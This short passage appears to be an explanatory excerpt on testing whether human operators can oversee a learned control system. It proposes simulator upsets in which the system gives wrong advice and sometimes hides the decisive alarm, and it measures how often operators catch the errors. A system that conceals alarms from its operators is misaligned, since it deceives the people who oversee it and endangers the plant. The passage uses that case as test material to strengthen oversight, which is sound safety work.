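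Providers could test whether human oversight is effective by giving working operators realistic upsets in a simulator. The learned system would be wrong in some of them, and in some cases it would hide the decisive alarm. The test would measure the share of operators who reject the error before the plant reaches its limit and the share who wrongly reject correct advice. If too few reject the errors in time, the designers can warn operators earlier or slow the process. Where neither is possible, an automatic protection that does not depend on the learned system has to prevent the harm.
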